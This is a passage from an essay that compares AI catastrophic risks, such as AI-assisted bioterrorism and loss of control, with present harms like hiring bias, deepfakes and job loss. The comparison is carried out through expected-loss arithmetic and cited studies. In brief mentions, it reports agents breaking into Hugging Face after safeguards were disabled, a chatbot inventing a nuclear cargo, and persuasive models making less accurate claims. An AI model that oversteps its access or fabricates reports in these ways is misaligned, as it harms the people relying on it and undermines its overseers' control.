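The remedies would avert 11,000 deaths a year on average. They would do this by preventing rare disasters, so in nearly every year they would make no visible difference. Both inputs are uncertain, so the next table shows the results with each input ten times smaller and ten times larger.

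| Deaths averted per year | Epidemic kills 100,000 | Epidemic kills 1 million | Epidemic kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities ten times lower | 110 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| Median expert's probabilities | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Probabilities ten times higher | 11,000 | 110,000 | 1,100,000 |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. At the lowest, the remedies would save about as many people as a modest improvement in one country's road safety, while at the highest they would save nearly as many as die on the world's roads each year, which the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates at 1.19 million.

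Whether the remedies are worth having also depends on what else the money could do. If they cost $1 billion a year, which is an invented figure, each death averted would cost about $91,000 in the middle of the table and about $9 million in the lowest case. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so the remedies would be worth the money by that measure even in the lowest case. But GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best of them can save a life for around $5,000, for example by giving out malaria nets. By that standard, the remedies would be about 18 times too expensive in the middle case.

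Another difficulty is that calculating expected loss requires a mean, while the study's headline figures are medians. If five experts answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, their median would be 0.3% but their mean would be about 2.3%, nearly all of it due to one person's answer. Using the mean gives that person much more influence, which is justified if he knows something the others don't, but not if he has misjudged the risk.

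The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial of how much models help people in the laboratory. They also thought that if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak would be only twice as likely. Someone who succeeds at laboratory tasks still has to want to cause an epidemic, get the materials, avoid the police and release something that spreads, so the risk of an epidemic need not rise as fast as laboratory skill.

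### Why past averages can mislead

Judging a danger by the harm it has done in an average year, as people often do, works badly if a few enormous events cause most of the harm. It works for road accidents because no single crash makes much difference to the total. Suppose that an event with a 1% yearly chance would kill 100 million people. Its expected loss is a million deaths a year, but there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that it would not happen in 50 years, in which case the average over that period would be zero.

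Statisticians say that such harms have a heavy tail, meaning that events become rarer only slowly as they become larger. A common formula is

P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−k)

where P(X ≥ x) is the chance that an event is at least as large as x. The smaller k is, the heavier the tail. If k is below 1, the mean has no limit in theory, and in practice the largest event so far tends to dominate the total.

Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, applied this idea to more than 13,000 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest event. Clauset and Woodard estimated that the chance of at least one attack that large during the period had been between 11% and 35%, and they got similar results using only attacks up to 1998. A careful analyst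 could therefore have seen before 2001 that such an attack was quite possible, even though the average attack had killed only a few people.

In their data, k is about 1.4 for attacks with at least ten deaths. An attack ten times as large is about 25 times as rare (10^1.4), so the largest attacks do not account for most of the deaths. Epidemics have a heavier tail. Marco Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics*, measured outbreaks since 1600 by the share of the world's population each killed per year, and found a k of about 0.71. An epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in intensity adds roughly twice as much to the total as the step below it.

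The attacks in Clauset and Woodard's data were overwhelmingly bombings and shootings, which stop killing when the explosives or bullets run out. If AI enabled terrorists to use contagious diseases, their worst attacks might follow the pattern of epidemics instead, and the past record of terrorism would be a poor guide to the expected loss. Nobody can confirm this from data, since no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic.

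The economist Martin Weitzman took the reasoning furthest in a 2009 paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people today should be willing to give up in order to have a little more in the future. An extra dollar is worth more to someone who has almost nothing, so the answer depends on

E[C^(−η)]

where C is future consumption as a share of today's, E means the average over all possible futures, and η is how fast the value of a dollar rises as people become poorer. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth. Unless each of these tenfold falls is more than 100 times as rare as the one before, the average grows without limit. Weitzman argued that ignorance alone can produce such a tail, because people with few observations do not even know how widely outcomes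 vary.

Weitzman's infinite result disappears once one assumes a limit to how bad things can get, and he recognised that the answer then depends heavily on where that limit is set. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about tails and preferences. The theorem is more useful as a warning that, for some dangers, the result of a cost-benefit calculation depends mostly on assumptions about the very worst cases, for which nobody has data.

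### Is bioterrorism 50 times the risk of a natural pandemic?

According to *Bill Gates Fearmongers “Grim” AI Cyberattack Surprises* (Watson, 2026), Gates told CNN in October 2026 that the chance of a bioterrorist attack was now "50 times the risk of a natural pandemic". The article is openly hostile to Gates. *Μπιλ Γκέιτς*, a report on the Greek news site Gazzetta, instead attributes the figure to an interview with *MIT Technology Review* and words it as about 50 times more frightening and more likely, by Gates's own estimate. Neither account includes a calculation.

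Published frequencies allow a rough check. Marani and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 at about 2%, and of one as severe as the 1918 influenza at about 0.25%, or once in 400 years. Gates gave a higher figure in January 2025, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years was 10–15%, or about 2.6–4% a year (Fortune, 2025).

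| Natural pandemic used for comparison | Yearly chance | 50 times that |
|---|---|---|
| As severe as 1918 (Marani and colleagues) | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| As severe as COVID-19 (Marani and colleagues) | about 2% | about 100% |
| Any natural pandemic (Gates, 2025) | 2.6–4% | 130–200% |

Gates's own figure for natural pandemics implies that the world should now expect more than one bioterrorist attack every year. Even the comparison with the 1918 pandemic gives a 12.5% chance. That is about eight times the median expert estimate of 1.5%, which was for a much smaller epidemic and assumed more capable AI models. If Gates meant the chance of a mass-casualty attack, he greatly overstated it.

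He might have been counting attacks of every size. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and frequent attacks on that scale are conceivable. But five deaths are hardly comparable to a pandemic, so the ratio would be little help in deciding which deserves more effort.

Gates might also have meant expected harm, which would fit the word "frightening" in the Greek report. The WHO estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that size gives an expected loss of 300,000 deaths a year. For the expected loss from attacks to be 50 times greater, it would have to be 15 million deaths a year. With a 1.5% chance of an attack, the average attack would have to kill a billion people. Gates mentioned that death toll to NBC, but 1.5% is the chance of an attack that kills more than 100,000 people, and the chance of one that kills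 a billion must be far smaller. Natural pandemics can also be worse than COVID-19, which raises their expected loss and so the number of deaths attacks would have to cause for the comparison to hold.

A more modest claim is easier to defend. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates compared the danger with COVID-19 in January 2026. His annual letter that month called it greater than the danger of a natural pandemic but didn't give a multiple. At a 1.5% yearly chance of an attack, an average of 20 million deaths per attack would match the expected loss from a pandemic like COVID-19. That toll is possible, but it is well above what anyone could infer from past attacks.

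### Disasters that leave no chance to learn

On CNN, Gates compared AI with cars, planes and medicines, which governments regulate to reduce the harm they do. The history of those rules suggests why extreme risks might need earlier action. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and in 1958 Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency. Legislators could learn from these disasters because almost all of the population was still alive and the country's institutions were intact.

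Nobody could learn in this way from a disaster that ended civilisation, and the lesson from one that killed hundreds of millions would come only after an intolerable loss of life. This is a reason to spend more on prevention than expected deaths alone would justify. This reason applies less to the epidemics in the worked example. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would be terrible, but governments could recover from it and change their rules.

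Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* the 2023 open letter cited, has given a more general reason for acting early. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, but Bostrom thinks this is due more to luck than to care, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

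Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that only states have built such weapons. Nobody could be sure of this difficulty before physicists had done the work. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with materials as ordinary as sand, glass and a battery. Few people would want to destroy a city, but some would, and cities could not have survived for long. Amodei applies the same reasoning about motive and ability to AI and biology.

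According to the hypothesis, continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some will act destructively. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

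The hypothesis is hard to test, since the balls already drawn from an urn don't show how many black ones are left. It also takes little account of protective inventions such as vaccines, which have made some natural diseases much less dangerous. Bostrom's most complete remedy would be worldwide surveillance close enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an attack, and he admits this could make a lasting tyranny possible. Someone may accept that the world is vulnerable and still think that remedy is worse than the risk.

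A more practical argument is that governments spend too little on preventing large disasters even when the danger is well known. In September 2019, about three months before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1–2 per person a year.

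Spending one or two dollars per person on preparation would cost roughly $8–15 billion a year worldwide. If a pandemic of that size has a 0.25% chance of happening each year, the same as another 1918 pandemic, the expected loss is about 160,000 lives and $11 billion a year. If preparation prevented only half of that loss, it would cost around $150,000 per death averted, before counting the economic savings. Rich countries routinely spend much more than that to save a life.

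The warning was one of many. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions had proposed improvements after the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19, found that governments had never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, funding covered only a fraction of the need. So governments do not always learn when they have the chance.

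Governments underprepare for rare disasters partly because voters don't reward preparation. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation before it. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Insurance does not make up for the lack of preparation either. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from their standard cyber policies, because the losses could be more than the market could cover.

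People who consider talk of AI extinction absurd can accept this argument, because it does not depend on any belief about superintelligence. It shows that the amount a society already spends on a rare disaster is weak evidence of how much it should spend. It does not show that AI risks in particular are neglected, since AI companies and governments now spend money on them that pandemic preparation never attracted.

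### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm urge readers to question the assumptions behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". Their caution is reasonable here, because multiplying one guess by another can produce a number that looks exact but that nobody has reason to trust.

The historical record could support a much lower estimate than the experts' median. Bill Gates had earlier warned that a terrorist pathogen might kill 30 million people. *Ignore Bill Gates*, a reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that few terrorists have ever considered biological agents and that even basic attacks take more skill than people assume. It predicts that these barriers will last for some time. It was right about the record, but its forecast came before today's language models,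 and whether they lower the barriers is in dispute.

A decade without a large human-caused epidemic would barely help anyone choose between two estimates of the yearly risk that differ fivefold. If the true yearly chance is 0.3%, the probability of such a decade is 97%. If the true chance is 1.5%, the probability is still 86%. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the results of the laboratory trial and each other's answers, but people can also converge on a mistake. The generalists among them predicted the trial better than the biosecurity and virology experts did, which is some evidence of skill, though at predicting an experiment rather than an epidemic.

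A government that spends nothing on screening DNA orders is acting as if the risk were very small, even if it refuses to estimate it. When the estimates are poor, it is sensible to look for measures that are worth their cost across most of the plausible range. Some are worth having even if bioterrorism never happens. The World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates thinks this is one of the greatest threats to humanity* (2017) quotes George Poste, a biodefence adviser who thought a serious bioterrorist attack unlikely and a dangerous natural disease very likely, but said that the preparation for both was the same. The case for early detection, clean indoor air and fast vaccine production does not depend on the 1.5% figure, but the case for filters on AI models does, because filters help only if someone would otherwise misuse the models.

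The arithmetic can also lead to absurd conclusions when the possible loss is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom retold in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a far larger reward the next day. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying. The mugger raises the promised reward until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal always maximises expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

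Some arguments about extinction multiply a very large number of lives by a very small change in risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 10^16 × 10^(−8), or 100 million, lives. Nobody can detect a change that small, or even tell whether a policy has raised or lowered the risk. Supporters of almost any project could claim such an effect, so the calculation cannot help a government choose between projects.

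One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how one divides it up. A 1.5% yearly chance is about one in 24,000 on any given day, so a person who applied Buffon's rule each day would never take precautions. A threshold has to apply to the whole period that a decision affects.

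For misuse, the better reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. The median expert's estimate of 1.5% a year amounts to about 14% over a decade, higher than many risks people insure against. The argument also doesn't depend on extinction or future generations. The Breakthrough essay cites a 2025 RAND study which found that a nuclear war could not cause extinction because there are too few warheads, though it might kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. The essay concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. This reply supports Gates and McCallum, who warn about attacks that people might carry out with present or near-future tools, much more than it supports anyone whose case depends on a tiny change in the odds of humanity's survival.

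Another complaint is that people who calculate expected losses tend to leave out harms that are certain, though the formula doesn't require this. A harm that is already happening has a probability of 1 and should count at its full size. So should the harms caused by prevention, such as when a strict filter turns away drug researchers. But deaths are much easier to add up than discrimination, lost trust or a worse education, and counting only deaths favours epidemics from the start. It also leaves out accumulative risk, the idea that many smaller harms may together leave society too weak to withstand a shock.

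Including the certain harms can change the order of priorities. Suppose biased hiring tools cost ten million applicants $500 each every year, a loss of $5 billion. At $13 million a life, the 11,000 deaths in the earlier table's middle case come to $143 billion, which makes the epidemic a much larger problem than the hiring tools. In the lowest case, 110 deaths come to about $1.4 billion, and the hiring tools are the larger problem. An employer can also test a hiring tool, correct it and check within months that the correction worked, whereas nobody may ever know whether a safeguard prevented an epidemic.

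## The argument for putting present harms first

People who give priority to AI's present harms care a good deal about being able to check whether a remedy has worked. They also argue that nobody doubts the harms exist, that most of the victims have little power, and that particular companies can be held responsible for the harms now.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave most of these reasons in March 2023, when DAIR published their reply to the open letter. They agreed with the letter's proposal to label synthetic media, which they had made themselves two years earlier. But they thought the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to imagined dangers and away from three harms already under way. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that enriched a few firms. Synthetic media were reproducing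 old prejudices and making reliable information harder to find. Power was also becoming concentrated in a few hands, which made inequality worse.

The argument resurfaced in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI was already causing harm and that the constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. The journalist Branko Marcetic considered the extinction debate largely irrelevant, writing in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that flawed AI was doing immense harm long before anyone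 had built superintelligence. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball called for urgent laws against fraud, AI-made images of child abuse, copyright infringement and deepfakes that undermine democracy.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder complaint to Axios in November. He said people should "obviously" worry about an apocalypse, but he was worried about "1,000 other things" that were already going to happen, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

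These writers disagree about how good AI is. Marcetic and Marcus think companies have oversold it, and Marcetic attributes much of the harm to people trusting it when it is wrong. Mollick calls it a "superhuman researcher" and worries about how employers will use something so capable. Some also see dangers beyond AI's present effects. Marcus expects it to cost lives and does not think self-regulation is enough, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). Ball accepts in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, though he thinks this could be hard in practice. They could therefore support much of what Gates and McCallum propose while rejecting Coxon's forecast.

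### Why start with harms that are already happening

Present harms have already happened, so nobody has to estimate their probability. Marcetic's most alarming example comes from a CNN report about the spring of 2026. An analyst in a US special operations command used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials looked into the analyst's report and called off the operation. Although the false report was real, the war it might have started was hypothetical. Marcetic adds that fighting between the United States and China could turn nuclear, so he too is asking readers to take an unlikely catastrophe seriously.

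He also blames AI for deaths in Iran. Citing Bloomberg, he writes that US Central Command staff cut target selection from hours to a few minutes by giving their intelligence to Maven, a Palantir system, and assumed it would catch any errors. It did not, and an American strike killed scores of schoolgirls. The deaths are certain, but AI's share of the blame is harder to establish because the staff decided how much checking to do.

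Supporters of this position also point out that many of the victims cannot protect themselves. DAIR's list includes immigrants at borders with automated surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering what models produce, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers took home less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

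Epidemics also hit poor people hardest, so the poverty of the victims is not in itself a reason to put present harms first. A stronger reason is that some other dangers attract help without a campaign. An engineered pandemic would threaten ministers, executives and their families, so they have their own reasons to prevent it. They have less personal reason to protect people who label abusive text for a living, because few of them will ever do that work. Even in the case of a pandemic, their self-interest may not be reliable. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that technology executives with fortunes and bunkers may think they are safer than they are, and that the people who bear most of the risk do not make the decisions.

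Present harms usually involve a company that a court or regulator can name. The DAIR statement says the builders of AI systems are responsible for what their products do, and calls for laws requiring them to disclose their training data and model designs. Ball thinks stories about rogue machines obscure this responsibility. Many news reports said that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, says OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. She says its staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. If she is right, the attack was a security failure by OpenAI. A court could also identify a developer whose model helped a terrorist, but suing it after a million deaths would do the victims little good.

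The argument from feedback, that legislators can see whether a rule against a present harm is working, is harder to answer. If a rule against voice-cloning fraud fails, the losses continue and legislators can try another. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy whom Ball quotes in Prospect, fears that building regulation around a "future fantasy" means giving up "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

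*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that tries to use smaller risks to check forecasts of extreme ones. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook has AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may show whether the forecasts are any good. This should work best when large and small harms have the same cause. Someone trying to predict a worse cyberattack on hospitals might learn from records of past ones, but records of biased hiring would not help with predicting an engineered virus.

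People who work on extreme risks get some feedback as well. The suppliers who filled an order for the 1918 influenza sequence can improve their checks, and researchers can test those checks by placing another order, though nobody can count the attacks that better checks prevent.

### Bias in hiring

Researchers have already learned something about biased hiring from feedback. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models with a method economists have long used on human employers. They made up pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. They showed each model one candidate at a time, with a real advertisement for an entry-level job, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. After 24,024 pairs, they subtracted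 each model's acceptance rate for Black-named candidates from its rate for White-named candidates.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, treated both candidates alike in most pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 2.1 percentage points across all 24,024 pairs. An earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models favoured White names by a statistically significant amount, and nine favoured Black names, two of them only weakly. The results for men and women followed a similar pattern, as these five models show.

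| Model | White minus Black acceptance (percentage points) | Male minus female acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers changed how they train their models after 2023, at first overcorrecting and then coming closer to equal treatment. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. The researchers also prompted the models themselves, whereas a commercial hiring product may rank candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them one by one, and may use much more information than a short profile. The test did not cover age or disability.

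Other audits have reached different results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three models rank imaginary candidates and found that the models favoured White names in 85% of statistical tests. But a count of tests does not show how much any applicant loses. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses their data, some nine million scores for equally qualified candidates, to describe how severe the consequences are. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design can affect its result about as much as a candidate's demographic group does. Researchers can measure bias in hiring, but a figure from one audit may not hold for another model, a different set of instructions or the following year's release.

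Even a small gap could matter if many employers use the same model. A prejudiced recruiter affects hiring at one company, and the applicant can try elsewhere, but a model that gives an applicant a lower score may do the same at every company that uses it.

### Jobs and learning

The evidence on jobs is weaker than people on either side tend to suggest. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In August 2025 they had put the gap at 13%, using payroll records for millions of American workers. They compared changes within the same firms, so a bad year at one firm cannot explain the gap, but other causes might. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which may have affected junior programmers more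 than their older colleagues.

In a September 2026 analysis, Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. This is compatible with the 19% figure. Suppose 20,000 of every 100,000 young workers would normally have the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall would mean 3,800 fewer of them in those jobs. If 3,000 found other work and 800 were unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points. Normal variation in a monthly survey could easily hide a rise that small. The 3,000 might earn less or learn less in the jobs they took instead, but unemployment figures would not measure that.

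Marcus doubts that AI is causing much unemployment. In Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI*, he argues that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway because of poor results or earlier overhiring. He cites Anthropic researchers, who found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI. The Los Angeles Times column, by contrast, includes job losses among today's real harms. So critics who want more attention for present harms disagree about whether job loss, one of the best-known of those harms, has begun.

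Mollick wants governments to encourage employers to use AI to help their staff rather than replace them, and his case does not depend on whether AI has already cost many jobs. The 2025 version of the payroll study gives him some support, since it found that employment had fallen mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. He told Axios that most chief executives he meets already know they do not want pure automation. If so, the danger may be smaller than he fears, though executives may well speak differently to a professor than to shareholders.

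Marcetic fears that students are leaving university without having learned to think. He writes that 95% of them now have AI do their work, but the survey report he cites describes using AI "with assignments", which could just mean asking for an explanation. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from a randomised trial of mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. Mollick's remark that AI both damages schools and could be a "universal tutor" fits these results well.

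### Persuasion and deepfakes

AI has become very good at persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that it beat debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuasion is not always harmful, and a donation to a good cause may be a benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues' larger 2025 study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political questions. More worryingly, it found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

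The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A real campaign would first have to find willing listeners, and its opponents could use the same tools. The studies therefore show that AI could mislead many voters, but they don't show that it has done so.

Studies of actual deepfakes have mostly found less effect on elections than people feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined cases from elections around the world that year. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that people could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Sceptics reason the same way when they say that a terrorist could find instructions with a search engine. In both cases the right measure is marginal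 risk, the risk AI adds to what people could already do. But Kapoor and Narayanan studied the tools of 2024, and today's fakes are more convincing and cost less to make.

Sexual images and fraud have done more demonstrable harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and has them removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The count depends partly on where its analysts look, but only a large change in their methods could explain a rise of that size. For fraud, the best evidence is still individual cases. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues he saw were fakes.

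### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many harms such as biased hiring tools and faked videos might together endanger civilisation, though hardly anyone thinks that one of them could do so by itself. She distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe that AI could cause. In the *decisive* kind, a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. In the *accumulative* kind, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

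The accumulation begins with harms that are serious but local. AI-made propaganda might reduce trust in officials, while automation increases inequality and criminals use AI to hack banks and hospitals. These harms make each other worse. People who distrust officials ignore their warnings about fraud, and people who have lost their savings are more receptive to propaganda. As this goes on, democratic institutions, markets and social trust become less able to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived, perhaps a recession or an epidemic, causes one system to fail. Because the systems depend on each other, the failure spreads until nobody can repair the damage.

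The formula for heavy-tailed harms, P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−k), illustrates how weaker resilience could raise the risk. If society had a 0.1% chance each year of suffering a shock too large to survive, and accumulated harms halved the size of shock it could withstand, the chance of collapse would rise by a factor of 2^k. That would make it about 0.16% a year with the k for epidemics since 1600 (0.71), and about 0.26% with the k for terrorist attacks (1.4). The 0.1% figure is invented, and Kasirzadeh does not give such a calculation, but her argument implies that weaker resilience would make every sort of shock more dangerous, including natural ones.

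If she is right, bias, propaganda and lost trust belong in any estimate of existential risk. They would also increase the damage from the attacks that Gates and Amodei fear, since people who distrust health authorities would be slower to accept a vaccine. Her argument is also a reason to prevent the final shock, so it supports screening DNA orders as well as regulating hiring tools.

The hypothesis is no easier to test than the forecasts of extinction that Vermeer calls prophecies. Nobody knows how to measure the resilience of a whole society, how much a given harm reduces it, or where the critical threshold lies. Kasirzadeh discusses what setting a threshold would involve but does not try to set one. Societies also recover and adapt. Banks improve their checks after a wave of fraud, and people become more suspicious of videos. A society would collapse only if the damage built up faster than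 it could recover and adapt.

The accumulation argument also creates a problem for people who put present harms first because those harms are certain. A faked video is a certain harm, but its contribution to a future collapse is as speculative as an engineered pandemic. Anyone who relies on the argument has to accept that an uncertain disaster can be a good reason to act today.

### Are present harms already in hand?

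Geoffrey Hinton gave one reply in a 2023 CNN interview, which Kasirzadeh cites, when he said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In a calculation of expected loss, a certain harm may still count for less than an unlikely but much larger disaster. The size of many present harms is also uncertain. Nobody knows how much of the shortfall in jobs for young people is due to AI, or how many votes deepfakes have changed.

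The reply is weaker against the argument from feedback. Even if two problems have equal expected losses, a government is more likely to reduce the one where it can see which measures work. The reply also does not address Mollick's worry that if people panic about extinction, they will be unable to talk about anything else.

Another reply is that courts, regulators and markets are already addressing present harms, so extra effort would do more good elsewhere. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to many of America's largest companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as "high risk", as Gao and colleagues note.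 When users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs in January 2026, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation and X restricted the feature within days. Commercial pressure has had some effect too. Futurism reports that the payments company Klarna reversed its decision to automate customer service 11 months after declaring the workers obsolete.

Much of this is slower or weaker than it looks. The Workday case began in 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), though the same law bans AI-made intimate imagery from December 2026. Markets correct a fault only if it costs the company money. Klarna's customers could complain about bad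 service, but a rejected job applicant does not buy the screening software, and a woman may not use the chatbot that someone else used to undress her in a photograph.

New York's law shows how little a rule can achieve when companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 bias audits. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool the law covers, but employers make that judgment themselves, so the investigators could not tell which ones were breaking the law.

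## Critics who fear a different catastrophe: loss of control and concentrated power

Some critics agree with Gates and McCallum that AI could cause a catastrophe, but disagree that terrorists and hostile states are the main danger. One group fears an AI system that nobody can control, whoever builds it. Another fears that governments and companies in democratic countries will use AI to seize power. Both groups think a debate centred on foreign enemies leads to the wrong precautions.

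### Why it might not matter who builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By "it" they mean superintelligence made with anything like today's methods. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the output is good, without understanding how the numbers produce it.
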